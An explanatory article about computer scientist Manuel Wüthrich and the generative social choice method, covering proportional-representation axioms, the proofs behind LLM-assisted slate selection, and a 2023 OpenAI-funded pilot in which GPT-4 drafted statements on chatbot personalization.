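# Manuel Wüthrich and generative social choice for aggregating public input to AI

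## Manuel Wüthrich's path from robotics to voting theory

Manuel Wüthrich is a computer scientist who worked on robots at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany, then moved to Harvard University to work on social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining individual preferences into a collective decision. He is one of seven researchers behind generative social choice, a way of gathering public opinion on open-ended questions. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. Participants give their opinions in their own words, and a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, helps turn those opinions into a handful of statements that represent the participants in proportion to their numbers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, funded the work through a program on democratic input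 to AI.

### From robot hands to group decisions

The online bibliography *Manuel Wüthrich* lists at least 38 papers from 2012 to 2024, and those from the first ten years all concern robotics or machine learning. The early ones deal mostly with state estimation, which means estimating an object's position and motion from noisy sensor readings. Later ones turn to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In 2020 Wüthrich and his co-authors presented TriFinger, an open-source three-fingered robot for research on how machines can learn to handle objects. A 2021 paper describes a cluster of robots for reproducible research on the same problem. The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* places him in the institute's Autonomous Motion and Empirical Inference departments.

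Wüthrich's first publication on social choice dates from 2023. On his undated profile page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes that he is now at Harvard's EconCS group, which works between economics and computer science, and that his interests are "decision making in groups" and the social impact of using machine learning in the real world. The EconCS Group's page, also undated, lists him as a postdoc. *Generative Social Choice* still gives Harvard as his affiliation in its March 2025 revision, the latest dated evidence of his post. He appears to have published no talk, interview or post about AI governance or safety.

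*Generative Social Choice* lists its authors alphabetically, as papers in theoretical computer science and economics usually do, so Wüthrich's name comes last. The order doesn't show who contributed what, and the results belong to the whole team. Readers from robotics or biology may misread his position, because the last author in those fields is often the head of the laboratory.

One of Wüthrich's Harvard papers, *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023), lists its authors out of alphabetical order, with him first. It is about how to pay for honest forecasts from people who stand to gain from the decision, such as a climate scientist with ties to construction companies who might overstate the risk of floods. In *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media* (2024), he and Fabian Baumann, Daniel Halpern, Ariel Procaccia, Iyad Rahwan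 and Itai Shapira study how much user engagement a platform must give up to show people a wider range of opinions.

He also has a second paper that relies on LLMs, though its title page misspells his name as "Würthrich". *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) addresses an old problem in economics. Buyers cannot judge a piece of information until they have seen it, but then they have no reason to pay for it. The team built a simulated market in which an LLM shops on a person's behalf. The LLM reads whole passages and buys the ones worth their price, and the system then erases the rest from its memory. In the study, LLMs had to answer 110 questions by buying passages from 725 research papers. Their answers improved when they could inspect passages before buying and when they had more to spend.

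The models had biases that led to irrational choices. Rahaman and colleagues tested, for instance, whether a model would pay for two rewordings of the same passage. Their best remedy was to have the model write a debate between a character who wants the best information and one who argues against overspending. In generative social choice, an LLM also judges texts on behalf of a person who has not read them.

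### Approval voting and justified representation

Social choice theory usually starts with a fixed list of options. Voters express preferences over the list, a rule picks the outcome, and theorists try to prove what the rule guarantees for any set of preferences. The list can severely limit the outcome. Fish and colleagues give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. A compromise could not win, however many people would have preferred one, because it was not on the ballot.

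In approval-based committee voting, each voter marks every candidate they approve of, and a rule uses these ballots to choose a committee of fixed size. The candidates can be comments rather than people, in which case the committee is the short list of comments that a city council will read.

Suppose 100 residents of a town vote on comments about traffic, and the council has time to read five. Fifty-one residents approve the same five comments in favour of closing the centre to cars, and the other 49 approve five comments against it. If the council reads the five comments with the most approvals, all of them will favour the closure, and the council won't hear that nearly half of the voters oppose it.

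In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) proposed a minimum standard that rules this out. With n voters and k places, each place corresponds to n/k voters. Justified representation (JR) requires that whenever at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of them approves somebody on the committee. In the town, n/k is 20, and the 49 opponents all approve the same comment, so a slate with no comment that any of them approves violates JR.

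Swapping one comment repairs the violation, since four comments for closure and one against satisfy JR. But JR is a weak standard. It can still leave 49% of the voters with a fifth of the places, and it guarantees nothing to a group of 19. Aziz and colleagues therefore define a stronger version, extended justified representation, which guarantees more to larger groups that agree on more candidates. If a group is big enough for two places and its members all approve the same two candidates, at least one member must approve two or more of the winners.

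Proportional Approval Voting meets both standards. It gives each voter one point for the first winner they approve, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on, and picks the committee with the highest total. In the town, three comments for closure and two against score 167 points, while the four-to-one slate scores about 155. Finding the best committee is slow when there are many candidates, and Aziz and colleagues show that a faster approximation can fail even plain JR.

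A simpler greedy rule is fast and does guarantee JR. It first picks the candidate with the most approvals and sets aside everyone who approves that candidate. It then picks the candidate with the most approvals among the voters who remain, and repeats this until the committee is full. Suppose that a group of n/k voters remains at the end and all of them approve candidate c. Then c had at least n/k remaining supporters in every round, and since the rule always picks the most popular candidate, each round must have set aside at least n/k voters. After k rounds, all n voters would have been set aside, so no such group can remain.

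This greedy rule matters for what follows. The process at the heart of *Generative Social Choice* resembles it, with an LLM supplying the candidates.

### Picking comments when nobody votes on all of them

The town example assumes that every resident has voted on every comment, which doesn't happen on real platforms such as Polis and Remesh. Polis is a website for large public discussions where participants write short comments and vote on whether they agree with comments by others. Remesh also collects free-form opinions. A discussion can produce thousands of comments, but a typical participant votes on only a small fraction of them, and a missing vote does not mean disapproval.

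Wüthrich's first paper on voting deals with this gap. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) treats each comment as a candidate and each agreement as an approval, and examines how a platform can choose a small, representative set of comments from incomplete ballots. The other authors are Ariel Procaccia, Jamie Tucker-Foltz and Wüthrich. The Swiss National Science Foundation supported Wüthrich. The preprint went online on 28 November 2022, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published the paper in 2023, and the journal *Theory and Decision* has accepted a later version.

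In the paper's setting, the platform chooses which comments to show each arriving participant and learns only how that person votes on them. Each set it shows is in effect a query to the electorate. The aim is to reach a representative slate without asking for too many votes.

Approval rates alone are not enough to guarantee JR, as a small example shows. Suppose a slate has room for two of three comments, X, Y and Z, and half of the participants approve each comment. In one possible electorate, half of the participants approve X and Y and the other half approve only Z. In a second, half approve X and Z and the other half only Y. In a third, half approve Y and Z and the other half only X. If each participant votes on only one comment, all three electorates produce the same data, with each comment at 50%. But if the slate is X and Y, half of the people in the first electorate approve nothing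 on it, and each of the other two possible slates has the same problem in one of the other electorates. No rule can therefore guarantee JR from such votes, however many people take part. To learn which comments have the same supporters, the platform needs the same person's votes on several comments.

The number of participants needed grows very quickly. With 1,000 comments and a slate of five, there are more than eight trillion possible slates. A participant who votes on 20 comments covers 15,504 of them, so a platform would need over 500 million participants for every slate to be judged by at least one person. Halpern and colleagues prove a more general result about non-adaptive algorithms, which choose the comments to show before any votes come in. Any such algorithm must gather an impractical amount of information before it can guarantee fair representation.

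They get around this by using earlier votes to choose which comments later participants see. The greedy rule illustrates how this reduces the number of participants needed, although the paper's algorithm may not work exactly this way. Once the platform has settled on four comments, it can ignore most of those trillions of sets and look only for which of the other 996 comments appeals to people who reject all four. So it shows each new participant the four comments plus 16 others. Sixty-three participants are enough to cover every remaining comment once, and 6,300 give each of them a hundred votes. Filling all five places with a hundred votes per comment takes about 28,000 participants. That is still a lot of people, but a national consultation could recruit them, and the number falls if the platform stops showing comments that early voters dislike.

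Halpern and colleagues use the same basic idea. Their algorithm shows incoming participants the comments that look promising based on previous votes. They prove that it satisfies commonly used standards of fair representation even when each participant votes on only a small fraction of the comments. Fish and colleagues describe the approach as learning-theoretic, meaning it draws conclusions about a whole population from a limited sample. They also mention a later refinement by Markus Brill and Jannik Peters.

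An adaptive system gives early participants more influence than later ones. If a campaign group shares the link first, its members' votes help decide which comments everyone else votes on. Dishonest votes are a separate worry, since JR-type standards are based on the approvals people report. Neither problem invalidates the theorems, but an organiser who wants the guarantee to hold in a real consultation has to consider who takes part and when.

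The team also tested the algorithm on data from Polis and Reddit and found that it produced representative slates. To simulate an adaptive platform, the researchers needed to know how each participant would have voted on any comment the algorithm might show. The real participants had not voted on most comments, so the researchers estimated the missing votes. The tests are therefore good evidence that the algorithm can handle realistic patterns of opinion, but weaker evidence about the actual people in those discussions, because some of each person's votes were estimated.

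A larger limitation comes from the task itself, which is to choose among comments that people have already written. JR only protects groups whose members all approve the same comment on the list. Suppose that 30 of the 100 residents want to close the town centre to cars at weekends and leave it open during the week, but nobody has posted that idea. They vote against every comment that proposes a full closure and every comment that opposes any closure. The group is large enough for a place on the slate and its members agree completely, but a slate that ignores them still satisfies JR because there is no comment they all approve.

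More votes would not help these residents. Someone or something has to write the missing comment, and the platform then has to estimate who would approve of it without asking everyone again. *Generative Social Choice* uses an LLM for both tasks and sets a stricter standard, balanced justified representation, which covers every statement anyone could write.

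## The 2023 theory of proportional representation over all possible statements

Fish and colleagues see two obstacles to applying classical voting theory to open questions. The first is that an idea nobody listed cannot win, as with the residents who want a weekend closure. The second is that ballots only record opinions about the listed options, so a process that generates a new statement halfway through has no votes on it and no way to tell which new statements are worth trying. An LLM can fill this gap by estimating from a person's own words how they would rate a statement they have never seen.

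Theorists can prove very little about what an LLM will do, so the framework that the team first posted in September 2023 has two parts. In the first, the researchers assume that the LLM gives perfect answers to certain precisely defined requests, called queries, and prove that a process using those queries represents people fairly. In the second, they test how well a real model answers the same queries. Fish and colleagues call the proofs future-proof because they remain valid as models improve. How useful the proofs are in practice still depends on models getting better at these queries.

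### Discriminative and generative queries

In the theory, every participant has a utility for every statement that anyone could write. The process can access these utilities only through queries.

A discriminative query takes one participant and one statement and returns the participant's utility for the statement. A generative query takes a group of participants and a number r and returns the statement, out of all possible statements, that maximizes the r-th highest utility within the group.

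The number r controls how many people the statement has to please. Suppose there are six participants and, to keep things simple, only three possible statements:

| Participant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Statement B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Statement C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With r = 3, the query compares the third-highest utility in each row, which is 4 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so it returns A. With r = 4, the values are 1, 1 and 2, so it returns C, which nobody loves or dislikes. With r = 6, it returns the statement with the highest minimum utility across participants. The processes below set r at or near n/k, the number of people each statement on the slate should represent.

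### Balanced justified representation

Balanced justified representation (BJR) starts by assigning each participant to one statement on the slate. The assignment must be balanced, which means that every statement gets n/k participants, rounded up or down where n/k is not a whole number. A slate satisfies BJR if some balanced assignment leaves no group with a justified complaint. A group has one if it contains at least n/k participants and there is a statement, on the slate or not, and a utility level θ such that

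- every member's utility for that statement is at least θ, and
- every member's utility for their own assigned statement is below θ.

If utilities are yes or no and the balance condition is dropped, BJR becomes ordinary JR. Fish and colleagues justify the balance condition with an example of three participants and a three-statement slate. Participants 1 and 2 approve α and α′, and participant 3 approves β and β′. The slate {α, β, β′} satisfies JR because everyone approves something on it, yet it gives one third of the people two thirds of the slate. Under BJR, each statement here must represent exactly one participant, so either participant 1 or participant 2 is assigned β or β′, which they don't approve. Since n/k is 1, that person alone is a large enough group to object, and the slate fails.

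Extended justified representation also rules out this slate, but by counting how many statements on it each person likes or, when utilities are graded, by adding up the utilities. Fish and colleagues think adding is wrong for opinion statements, and give an example with two participants and two places on the slate. Each participant has a statement that fits them precisely, α₁ for the first and α₂ for the second, worth 3 to that person and 0 to the other. Two vaguer statements, β and β′, are each worth 2 to both participants. The total for each person is 4 with {β, β′} and only 3 with {α₁, α₂}, so the additive axioms reject the specific statements in favour of the vague ones, while BJR accepts only {α₁, α₂}.

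The better answer depends on what the slate is for. A voter may well want several allies on a city council, but someone whose opinion appears in a summary mainly needs one statement that states it accurately, and a second, vague statement adds little. In 1995, the political scientist Burt Monroe introduced the idea of dividing voters into groups of equal size, each with its own representative.

BJR implies JR, but Fish and colleagues prove that it neither implies nor follows from extended justified representation and several related axioms. In one of their examples, six participants share a slate of four statements, and three of them all approve the same two statements. A slate can satisfy BJR while including only one statement that any of the three approve, and only two of them approve it. The third approves nothing on the slate, but n/k is 1.5, so an objection needs at least two people.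 Half of the participants therefore get a quarter of the slate. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2026) proves that BJR is similarly independent of the paper's own axiom, diverse representation.

The common level θ makes it harder for a group to object. A more natural rule would let a group object whenever all its members prefer the same other statement to their own, but then there may be no acceptable slate. In one example, three people have circular tastes. The first likes α best and γ second, the second likes β best and α second, and the third likes γ best and β second. Another trio has the same pattern over three other statements, and the slate has room for three statements in total, so one of the trios gets at most one of its statements. If that statement is α, the second and third people both prefer β, and two people are enough to object because n/k = 2. If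 it is β or γ, a different pair can object in the same way. Requiring a common level avoids this problem, but it also ignores some groups whose members could all do better.

In the September 2023 version, participants either approved a statement or didn't, and the team aimed for JR and extended justified representation rather than BJR. The process for extended justified representation needed an LLM that could write a statement distinct from those on a given list, but GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, often returned one close to a statement already on the list. The later process for BJR doesn't require the LLM to do this.

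### Process 1

Process 1 builds the slate one statement at a time. In each round it does the following:

1. It makes a generative query about all participants who do not yet have a statement, with r = n/k, and adds the result to the slate.
2. It makes a discriminative query for each of these participants to find their utility for the new statement.
3. It assigns the statement to the n/k of them with the highest utilities and removes those people from the later rounds.

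After k rounds the slate is full and everyone has a statement. When n/k isn't a whole number, the process removes slightly more participants in some rounds than in others. With 100 participants and five statements, it needs five generative queries and 300 discriminative ones (100 in the first round, then 80, 60, 40 and 20).

For the six participants in the table and k = 2, r is 3. The first query returns A, and participants 1 to 3 leave with a utility of 4 each. Among participants 4 to 6, the third-highest utility is 0 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so the second query returns B. The slate is {A, B}, and everyone has a utility of at least 3 for their own statement.

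BJR allows a statement to appear twice, so {C, C} is a possible slate. It gives everyone a utility of 2, but it violates BJR because participants 1 to 3, who are exactly n/k people, would all get 4 from A.

Theorem 2 states that Process 1 always satisfies BJR if the queries are perfect. The short proof starts with any group of at least n/k participants who all have a utility of at least θ for some statement X.

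Everyone leaves at some point, so there is a first round in which Process 1 removes a member of the group. The whole group is still present at the start of that round, so at least n/k of the remaining participants have a utility of at least θ for X, and the n/k-th highest utility for X is at least θ. The generative query returns the statement with the greatest n/k-th highest utility, so that value is also at least θ for the chosen statement. The process then removes the n/k people who like this statement most, and each of them has a utility of at least θ for it. One of them belongs to the group and has therefore been assigned a statement worth at least θ to them, so the group has no justified complaint.

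Nothing in this argument depends on how many statements there are, or on anyone having written X down.

### When the model cannot read everyone's opinion

The first generative query in Process 1 covers all n participants. In practice, the prompt must include enough text about each person for the LLM to infer what they would accept, which can take hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) per person. The standard GPT-4 of 2023 could handle about 8,000 tokens. Newer models accept far longer prompts, but a national consultation could still exceed their limits. Fish and colleagues therefore ask what a process can guarantee if each generative query covers only a limited number of people.

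Proposition 3 shows that groups of (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people are too small, however many queries the process makes. For n = 100 and k = 5, that is 16 people. Suppose everyone approves one popular statement, and every group of up to 16 people also has a statement that only its members approve. A query about 16 people can return either statement, since all 16 approve both, and in the worst case it always returns the one that only they approve. At most 80 people then approve any of the five statements on the slate. The remaining people, at least 20, approve nothing on the slate but all approve the popular statement, and 20 people are enough to violate even JR.

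The September 2023 version includes a process that achieves JR using queries about groups of only n/k people, or 20 out of 100. It makes a query about every possible group of that size, and 100 people can form more than 500 billion billion such groups.

Theorem 5 shows that a cleverer search won't generally help. If each generative query covers n/8 participants, any process that guarantees BJR, or even JR, needs at least (2/k)e^(n/12k) queries in the worst case. The theorem adds nothing for slates of up to six statements, because Proposition 3 already rules out queries of that size. With k = 8 statements, the bound is less than one query for 96 participants, about 5,500 for 960 and 6.7 × 10⁴² for 9,600.

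The proof again uses a case where unpopular statements keep the process from finding popular ones. With 960 participants and eight places, it sorts people at random into four camps of about 240, and everyone in a camp approves that camp's popular statement. Every possible group of 60 people also has its own unpopular statements. A query about 120 people includes about 30 from each camp, so an unpopular statement with 60 supporters among them has more support than any popular one. The process only finds a popular statement if it chooses a group with more than 60 people from one camp, which is extremely rare. Otherwise, at most 480 people approve any of its eight statements. At least one camp then has 120 or more people who approve none of the eight, even though they all approve the same popular statement.

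### Sampling and the VC dimension

These examples require a strange population, in which any random handful of people has a statement that appeals to all of them and to nobody else. Real opinions have more structure. If a statement about taxes appeals to both the far left and the far right, it will probably appeal to some people in between.

Fish and colleagues measure this structure with the VC dimension, a concept from learning theory named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest group of people that statements can split in every possible way. For every subset of the group, some statement must give everyone in the subset at least a certain level of utility and everyone else in the group less.

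If people stand on a line from left to right and each statement appeals to one continuous stretch of it, d is 2. This is because a stretch can cover both, either one or neither of two people, but it can't cover the outer two of three people without the one in the middle. Fish and colleagues give an example with three such dimensions (social views, fiscal views and religion), where each statement appeals to a box-shaped region and d is 6. In the examples behind the impossibility proofs, d grows with the population.

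If d is limited, a random sample can represent the population, so Process 2 draws a fresh sample of participants in each of its k rounds. It discards those who already have a statement and makes a generative query about the rest. It then uses discriminative queries to predict how everyone still without a statement would rate the new one. Each of these queries covers one person, so a larger population doesn't make any prompt longer.

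For k = 5, the sample is large enough that, with high probability, the share of the sample that likes any statement is within one percentage point of the share in the population. If 20% of the population have not yet been removed and would all rate some statement at least θ, then at least 19% of the sample would too. The process looks for the statement that does best among its top 19% of the sample. At least 18% of the population must rate that statement at least as highly, and the process removes that many people. Five rounds cover 90% of the population. The process spreads the other 10% over the slate to balance the assignment, and they are too few to be entitled to a statement of their own.

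Process 2 satisfies BJR with probability at least 1 − δ (Theorem 6), where δ is the risk of failure the organiser accepts. The sample size is of order k⁴(d + log(k/δ)), which doesn't depend on the population size n, so the same sample size would work for a city or a country.

The required sample is large, however, so sampling only helps with large populations. The formula multiplies k⁴(d + log(k/δ)) by 16 and by a constant that the paper leaves unspecified, and k⁴ is already 625 for k = 5. If that constant were 1, a slate of five with d = 6 and a 5% risk of failure would need about 106,000 people per sample. Process 2 includes everyone when the population is no more than twice the sample size, so sampling would not reduce the input for a survey of 100 people. At hundreds of tokens per person, 106,000 opinions would run to tens of millions of tokens. Theorem 6 shows that the required sample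 size stops growing with the population, but it does not yet make the prompts short enough to be workable.

Smaller samples may be enough in practice. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (Kehne, 2026) studies a related problem with a fixed list of candidates. It finds that the best known method needs roughly k⁴ sampled ballots for JR-type guarantees, and that every method needs at least about k³ in the worst case. Fewer were enough for real ballots from participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money.

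### What the guarantee leaves out

Theorems 2 and 6 assume perfect answers, and one wrong answer can break the guarantee. Suppose the LLM in the six-person example predicts a utility of 1 instead of 4 for participant 3 and statement A. The third-highest utility for A drops to 1, so Process 1 picks B first and removes participants 4 to 6. In the second round it picks C, and participants 1 to 3 get a utility of 2, although A is worth 4 to each of them. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) proves a weaker guarantee for queries with limited errors.

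The generative query is the harder one to trust because nobody can search through all possible statements to check whether the LLM has found the best one. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) call such queries "much harder to implement" than drawing random statements from a fixed source, which is all their own method needs. Two of the five authors, Paul Gölz and Ariel Procaccia, also worked on *Generative Social Choice*.

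For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose that participants check the finished slate. They would vote on it together with statements written by other participants, and the organiser would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a BJR violation. This would catch many errors, but not the omission of a statement that neither the LLM nor any participant had thought of.

Like JR, BJR guarantees nothing to groups smaller than n/k. A larger group can complain, but its complaint fails if a single member is satisfied, even if all the others are badly represented.

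Finally, the theorems take participants' utilities as given, but real participants may misrepresent their views to get a better result. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, shows that under mild conditions, no rule for choosing a committee from approval ballots can be even weakly proportional and also prevent voters from gaining by hiding some of their approvals. Typically, a voter free rides by concealing support for a candidate who will win anyway, so that the rule treats them as unrepresented and elects another candidate they support. Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, find a similar conflict when one option can fill several places, as it can on the slates here.

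Both results measure a voter's gain by the number of places that go to options they approve. These results do not apply directly to Process 1, because BJR gives each person one statement, but free riding works there too. Suppose that four people are to get two statements. For X, Ann has a utility of 6, Ben 5 and Dan 4. For Y, Ben has 6 and Cem 3. For Z, Cem has 4 and Dan 3. All other utilities are 0. If everyone is honest, the first round assigns X to Ann and Ben, and the second assigns Z to Cem and Dan. If Ben's answers hide that he likes X, the first round still picks X but assigns it to Ann and Dan. The second round then assigns Y to Ben and Cem, so Ben gets his favourite statement and Cem's utility falls from 4 to 3.

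## The OpenAI grant and the 2023 pilot on chatbot personalization

On 25 May 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments with democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. The call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), listed policy questions that need more than a yes-or-no answer. Fish and colleagues chose one for their pilot: how far should AI assistants like ChatGPT adapt to a user's tastes and preferences? OpenAI wrote that the experiments were not meant to be binding, "at least for now", and that the answers mattered less than better methods for reaching them.

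OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its January report, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance picked the ten winners. OpenAI (2023) listed Fish, Gölz, Procaccia, Rusak, Shapira and Wüthrich under Generative Social Choice in the team list it published with the projects' code, but not David Parkes, the paper's seventh author. OpenAI also thanked Procaccia and more than 20 other people in the acknowledgments of the original call.

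The teams presented their work at OpenAI in September 2023. In the transcript of this Demo Day, OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), Gölz explains the method and Wüthrich then explains why the team was moving from yes-or-no approval to several levels. In their experiments, the wording of a yes-or-no question had in effect set the threshold for approval. More people will approve a statement if they only have to agree with it broadly than if it has to capture their whole opinion. The November version of the paper, which contains the pilot, uses graded ratings.

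In its January report, OpenAI wrote that the team's method "highlights a few key positions" to show the range of opinions while finding some common ground. Three other teams looked for proposals with strong support across polarized groups. One of them, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines that each had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. But in every session, this team found a small group who thought it wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions and who strongly disagreed with the outcomes of majority voting. A slate of several statements can include a view like theirs if enough people share it.

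### The opinions behind the slate

The team surveyed two samples of 100 US residents each on 1 and 2 November 2023. It recruited them through the online platform Prolific and matched both samples to the US population by age, sex and race. The generation sample supplied the opinions, and the validation sample rated the resulting slate. The samples totaled 200 people, though OpenAI had said in its call that it expected at least 500.

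People in the generation sample began with a short introduction and three scenarios. One scenario asked whether a chatbot should mention a possible pregnancy when a woman who has recently mentioned nausea and fatigue asks whether to drink red or white wine with fish. Participants then described in their own words the trade-offs of personalization, the rules they would impose on all chatbot companies, and the best arguments for and against those rules.

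Finally, they rated six example statements by how well each captured their full opinion, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("perfectly"), and briefly explained each rating. GPT-4 had written these examples without seeing anyone's answers. They ranged from a complete ban on personalization to a chatbot that predicts what its user needs.

### How GPT-4 answered the queries

For discriminative queries, which predict one participant's rating of one statement, Fish and colleagues used the GPT-4 base model, the version before OpenAI trained it on human feedback to behave like an assistant. The method needed the model's probabilities, which OpenAI did not then make available for the assistant version. The team also cites a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that such training can bias a model towards the opinions of certain groups.

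The prompt contained the participant's written answers and their ratings of the example statements, followed by the new statement and a blank for its rating. GPT-4 assigns a probability to each possible rating, and the team used the average weighted by these probabilities. If "mostly" (3) has a probability of 60% and "perfectly" (4) has a probability of 40%, the predicted rating is 3.4. Fractional ratings almost never tie, which helps when picking the 20 people who like a statement most.

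To test the predictions, the team hid one of each participant's six ratings at a time and had GPT-4 predict it from the other five. GPT-4's 600 predictions were typically within one step of the true rating. The averages leaned towards the middle of the scale, since a true rating of 4 can only be underestimated. Fish and colleagues point out that this does no harm by itself, because their process depends only on the order of the ratings. That holds if the predictions compress everyone's ratings in the same way, but compressing some people's ratings more than others' would change the order.

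The test was also easier than the real task in one respect. The examples differed so much that a rough idea of someone's attitude to personalization would help a lot in predicting their ratings, while the candidates for the slate were often much more alike.

Generative queries, which ask for the best statement for a group, caused more trouble. The full answers of 100 people did not fit into GPT-4's prompt, so the team first had an LLM summarize each person's opinions. It then tried a single prompt containing all the summaries and ran into three problems:

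- The output changed with small details, such as the wording of the prompt or the order of the participants.
- GPT-4 largely ignored r, the number of people the statement had to please.
- For large groups, the statements tended to be bland, probably because GPT-4 was trying to satisfy everyone.

The team therefore had GPT-4 write several candidate statements from different sets of people. Some prompts covered everyone who still lacked a statement, and one covered five people picked at random. Others covered like-minded groups, which the team formed by picking a random participant and using GPT-4's predictions to find the five or ten people who agreed most with that person. GPT-4 then predicted how every remaining participant would rate each candidate, and the team kept the candidate whose r-th highest predicted rating was greatest.

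Fish and colleagues compared these sources in 50 trials. In each, they drew 40 of the 100 participants and looked for a statement that at least 20 of them would rate highly. Statements written for six like-minded people were the most reliable, and their 20th-highest predicted rating was always above 2.7. But they beat the other sources in only about a third of the trials, so it was worthwhile to generate several candidates and keep the best. The team did not run larger comparisons because this one required 8,000 predictions and cost about $500.

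### The slate and its ratings

The prompt told GPT-4 to advocate one specific view rather than summarize them all, and to give a single rule, a reason and an example. The process selected five statements, which call for chatbot makers to:

1. give users control over how far personalization goes and what data they supply;
2. let users choose whether the chatbot can remember their data;
3. put privacy and data security first, and use data only with explicit consent;
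4. avoid false or misleading information;
5. emphasize privacy and require consent for data collection, to protect personal security and mental health.

The validation sample read the same introduction and rated all five statements. The team then assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the total of their ratings. Of the 100 people, 75 rated their assigned statement as capturing their opinion "perfectly" and 18 "mostly". Nobody rated another statement higher than the one they were assigned, so requiring equal groups did not give anyone a worse match.

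Of the seven people who gave lower ratings, four did so because they did not trust companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe, and three because they thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the privacy risks.

### How much the ratings prove

Four of the five statements concern privacy and user control, a lot of repetition for a slate meant to show a range of opinions. This surprised Fish and colleagues, who went back to check the original answers. Of the 100 people in the generation sample, 61 had raised privacy or data security and 38 had suggested user control. In total, 72 had raised at least one of these themes, which the team considers enough to justify giving them 80% of the slate.

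The figures for truthfulness support this. Of the 48 people who mentioned it, 32 also mentioned privacy or user control. The other 16 are fewer than the 20 people whom one statement represents. Still, counting mentions is a rough check, because a person can mention privacy in passing and care far more about something else.

Fish and colleagues add that, as far as they can tell, the survey's introduction did not prime people to think about privacy. It didn't use the word, but it did explain that a personalized chatbot might use information such as users' age or where they live, and that some people consider this risky. The survey may therefore have contributed to the emphasis on privacy.

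The pilot also had no rival slate for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the 75% is due to the method and how much to statements that few people would object to. For example, one of the six example statements, which GPT-4 wrote with no input from participants, says that chatbots should always offer an opt-out from personalization. Of the 100 people in the generation sample, 49 rated it as capturing their opinion "perfectly", and only three chose "poorly" or "not at all".

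Fish and colleagues note that the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the generation sample had spent much longer thinking about the subject before rating anything. But if one generic statement can satisfy about half of a sample, five might satisfy many more. A fair test would have been to show some of the validation sample a slate that GPT-4 wrote without reading any opinions.

Fish and colleagues also report that each group of 20 clearly preferred its own statement, and they take this as evidence that the slate captures real differences of opinion. Part of this pattern comes from the assignment itself, because people sorted by their highest ratings will rate their own statement highly even if the differences are mostly noise. The evidence would be more convincing if people kept the same preferences when they rated the statements again a week later.

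Another objection is that GPT-4 helped judge its own output. It wrote the candidates, and its predictions determined which people were like-minded and which candidate won. The people in the generation sample never saw the slate. If GPT-4 overestimates how much people like a certain kind of phrasing, candidates with that phrasing will tend to win, and a larger pool makes it more likely that GPT-4 overrates the winner. The 50 trials have the same weakness because they were also decided by predicted ratings.

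The validation sample partly answers this objection. Its ratings came from people, and GPT-4 played no role in matching those people to statements, so a slate that GPT-4 rated highly but people disliked would have done badly. But people rated only the statements they were shown, and a better statement may have been left off the slate because GPT-4 underrated it.

For the same reason, the pilot could not establish that the slate satisfies BJR. A violation would require a group of at least 20 people with a justified complaint. The 75 people who chose "perfectly" cannot belong to such a group, since no rating is higher, so all its members would have to come from the other 25. At least 13 of them would already have chosen "mostly", and since BJR requires a common level, the whole group would have to rate the new statement "perfectly". Fish and colleagues consider this unlikely but do not rule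 it out. Their judgment is reasonable, given how varied the complaints of the least satisfied people were.

Both samples came from an online platform, and matching them by age, sex and race does not make them representative in other ways. According to OpenAI, some of the grant teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism correlated with more enthusiasm for how AI models behave.

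Fish and colleagues did not regard the process as ready for important decisions. They had not protected it against participants who hide instructions to the LLM in their answers, and they warned that an LLM's biases against certain groups or viewpoints could distort the slate. They considered the lack of transparency perhaps the biggest challenge. As one remedy, they suggested replacing each generative query with a round in which participants and LLMs both propose statements and people vote on them. This would make the result more legitimate but the process much harder to scale up.

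### Public input at OpenAI after the grants

In the January 2024 report, OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input on model behavior and run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. In VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR* that month, Teddy Lee, a product manager on the new team, said OpenAI gave the grants partly to learn from people already working on the problem. He called it "a very intimidating space to step into" but saw many ways for OpenAI to discover its blind spots.

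Lee gave a fuller answer in an April 2024 talk, published as OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024). He argued that nobody should trust a single small group to always make the best choices for the rest of humanity. He also acknowledged that public input could benefit the company by making people more willing to use the models, helping OpenAI avoid harsher laws and making its products sell better in local markets. The consultation can be sincere despite these motives, but input that changed very little would serve them just as well.

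In the same talk, Lee said the team was incorporating "a number of the grant prototypes" into OpenAI's development and deployment processes, but he did not say which. He presented five of the ten projects as examples, and generative social choice was not among them.

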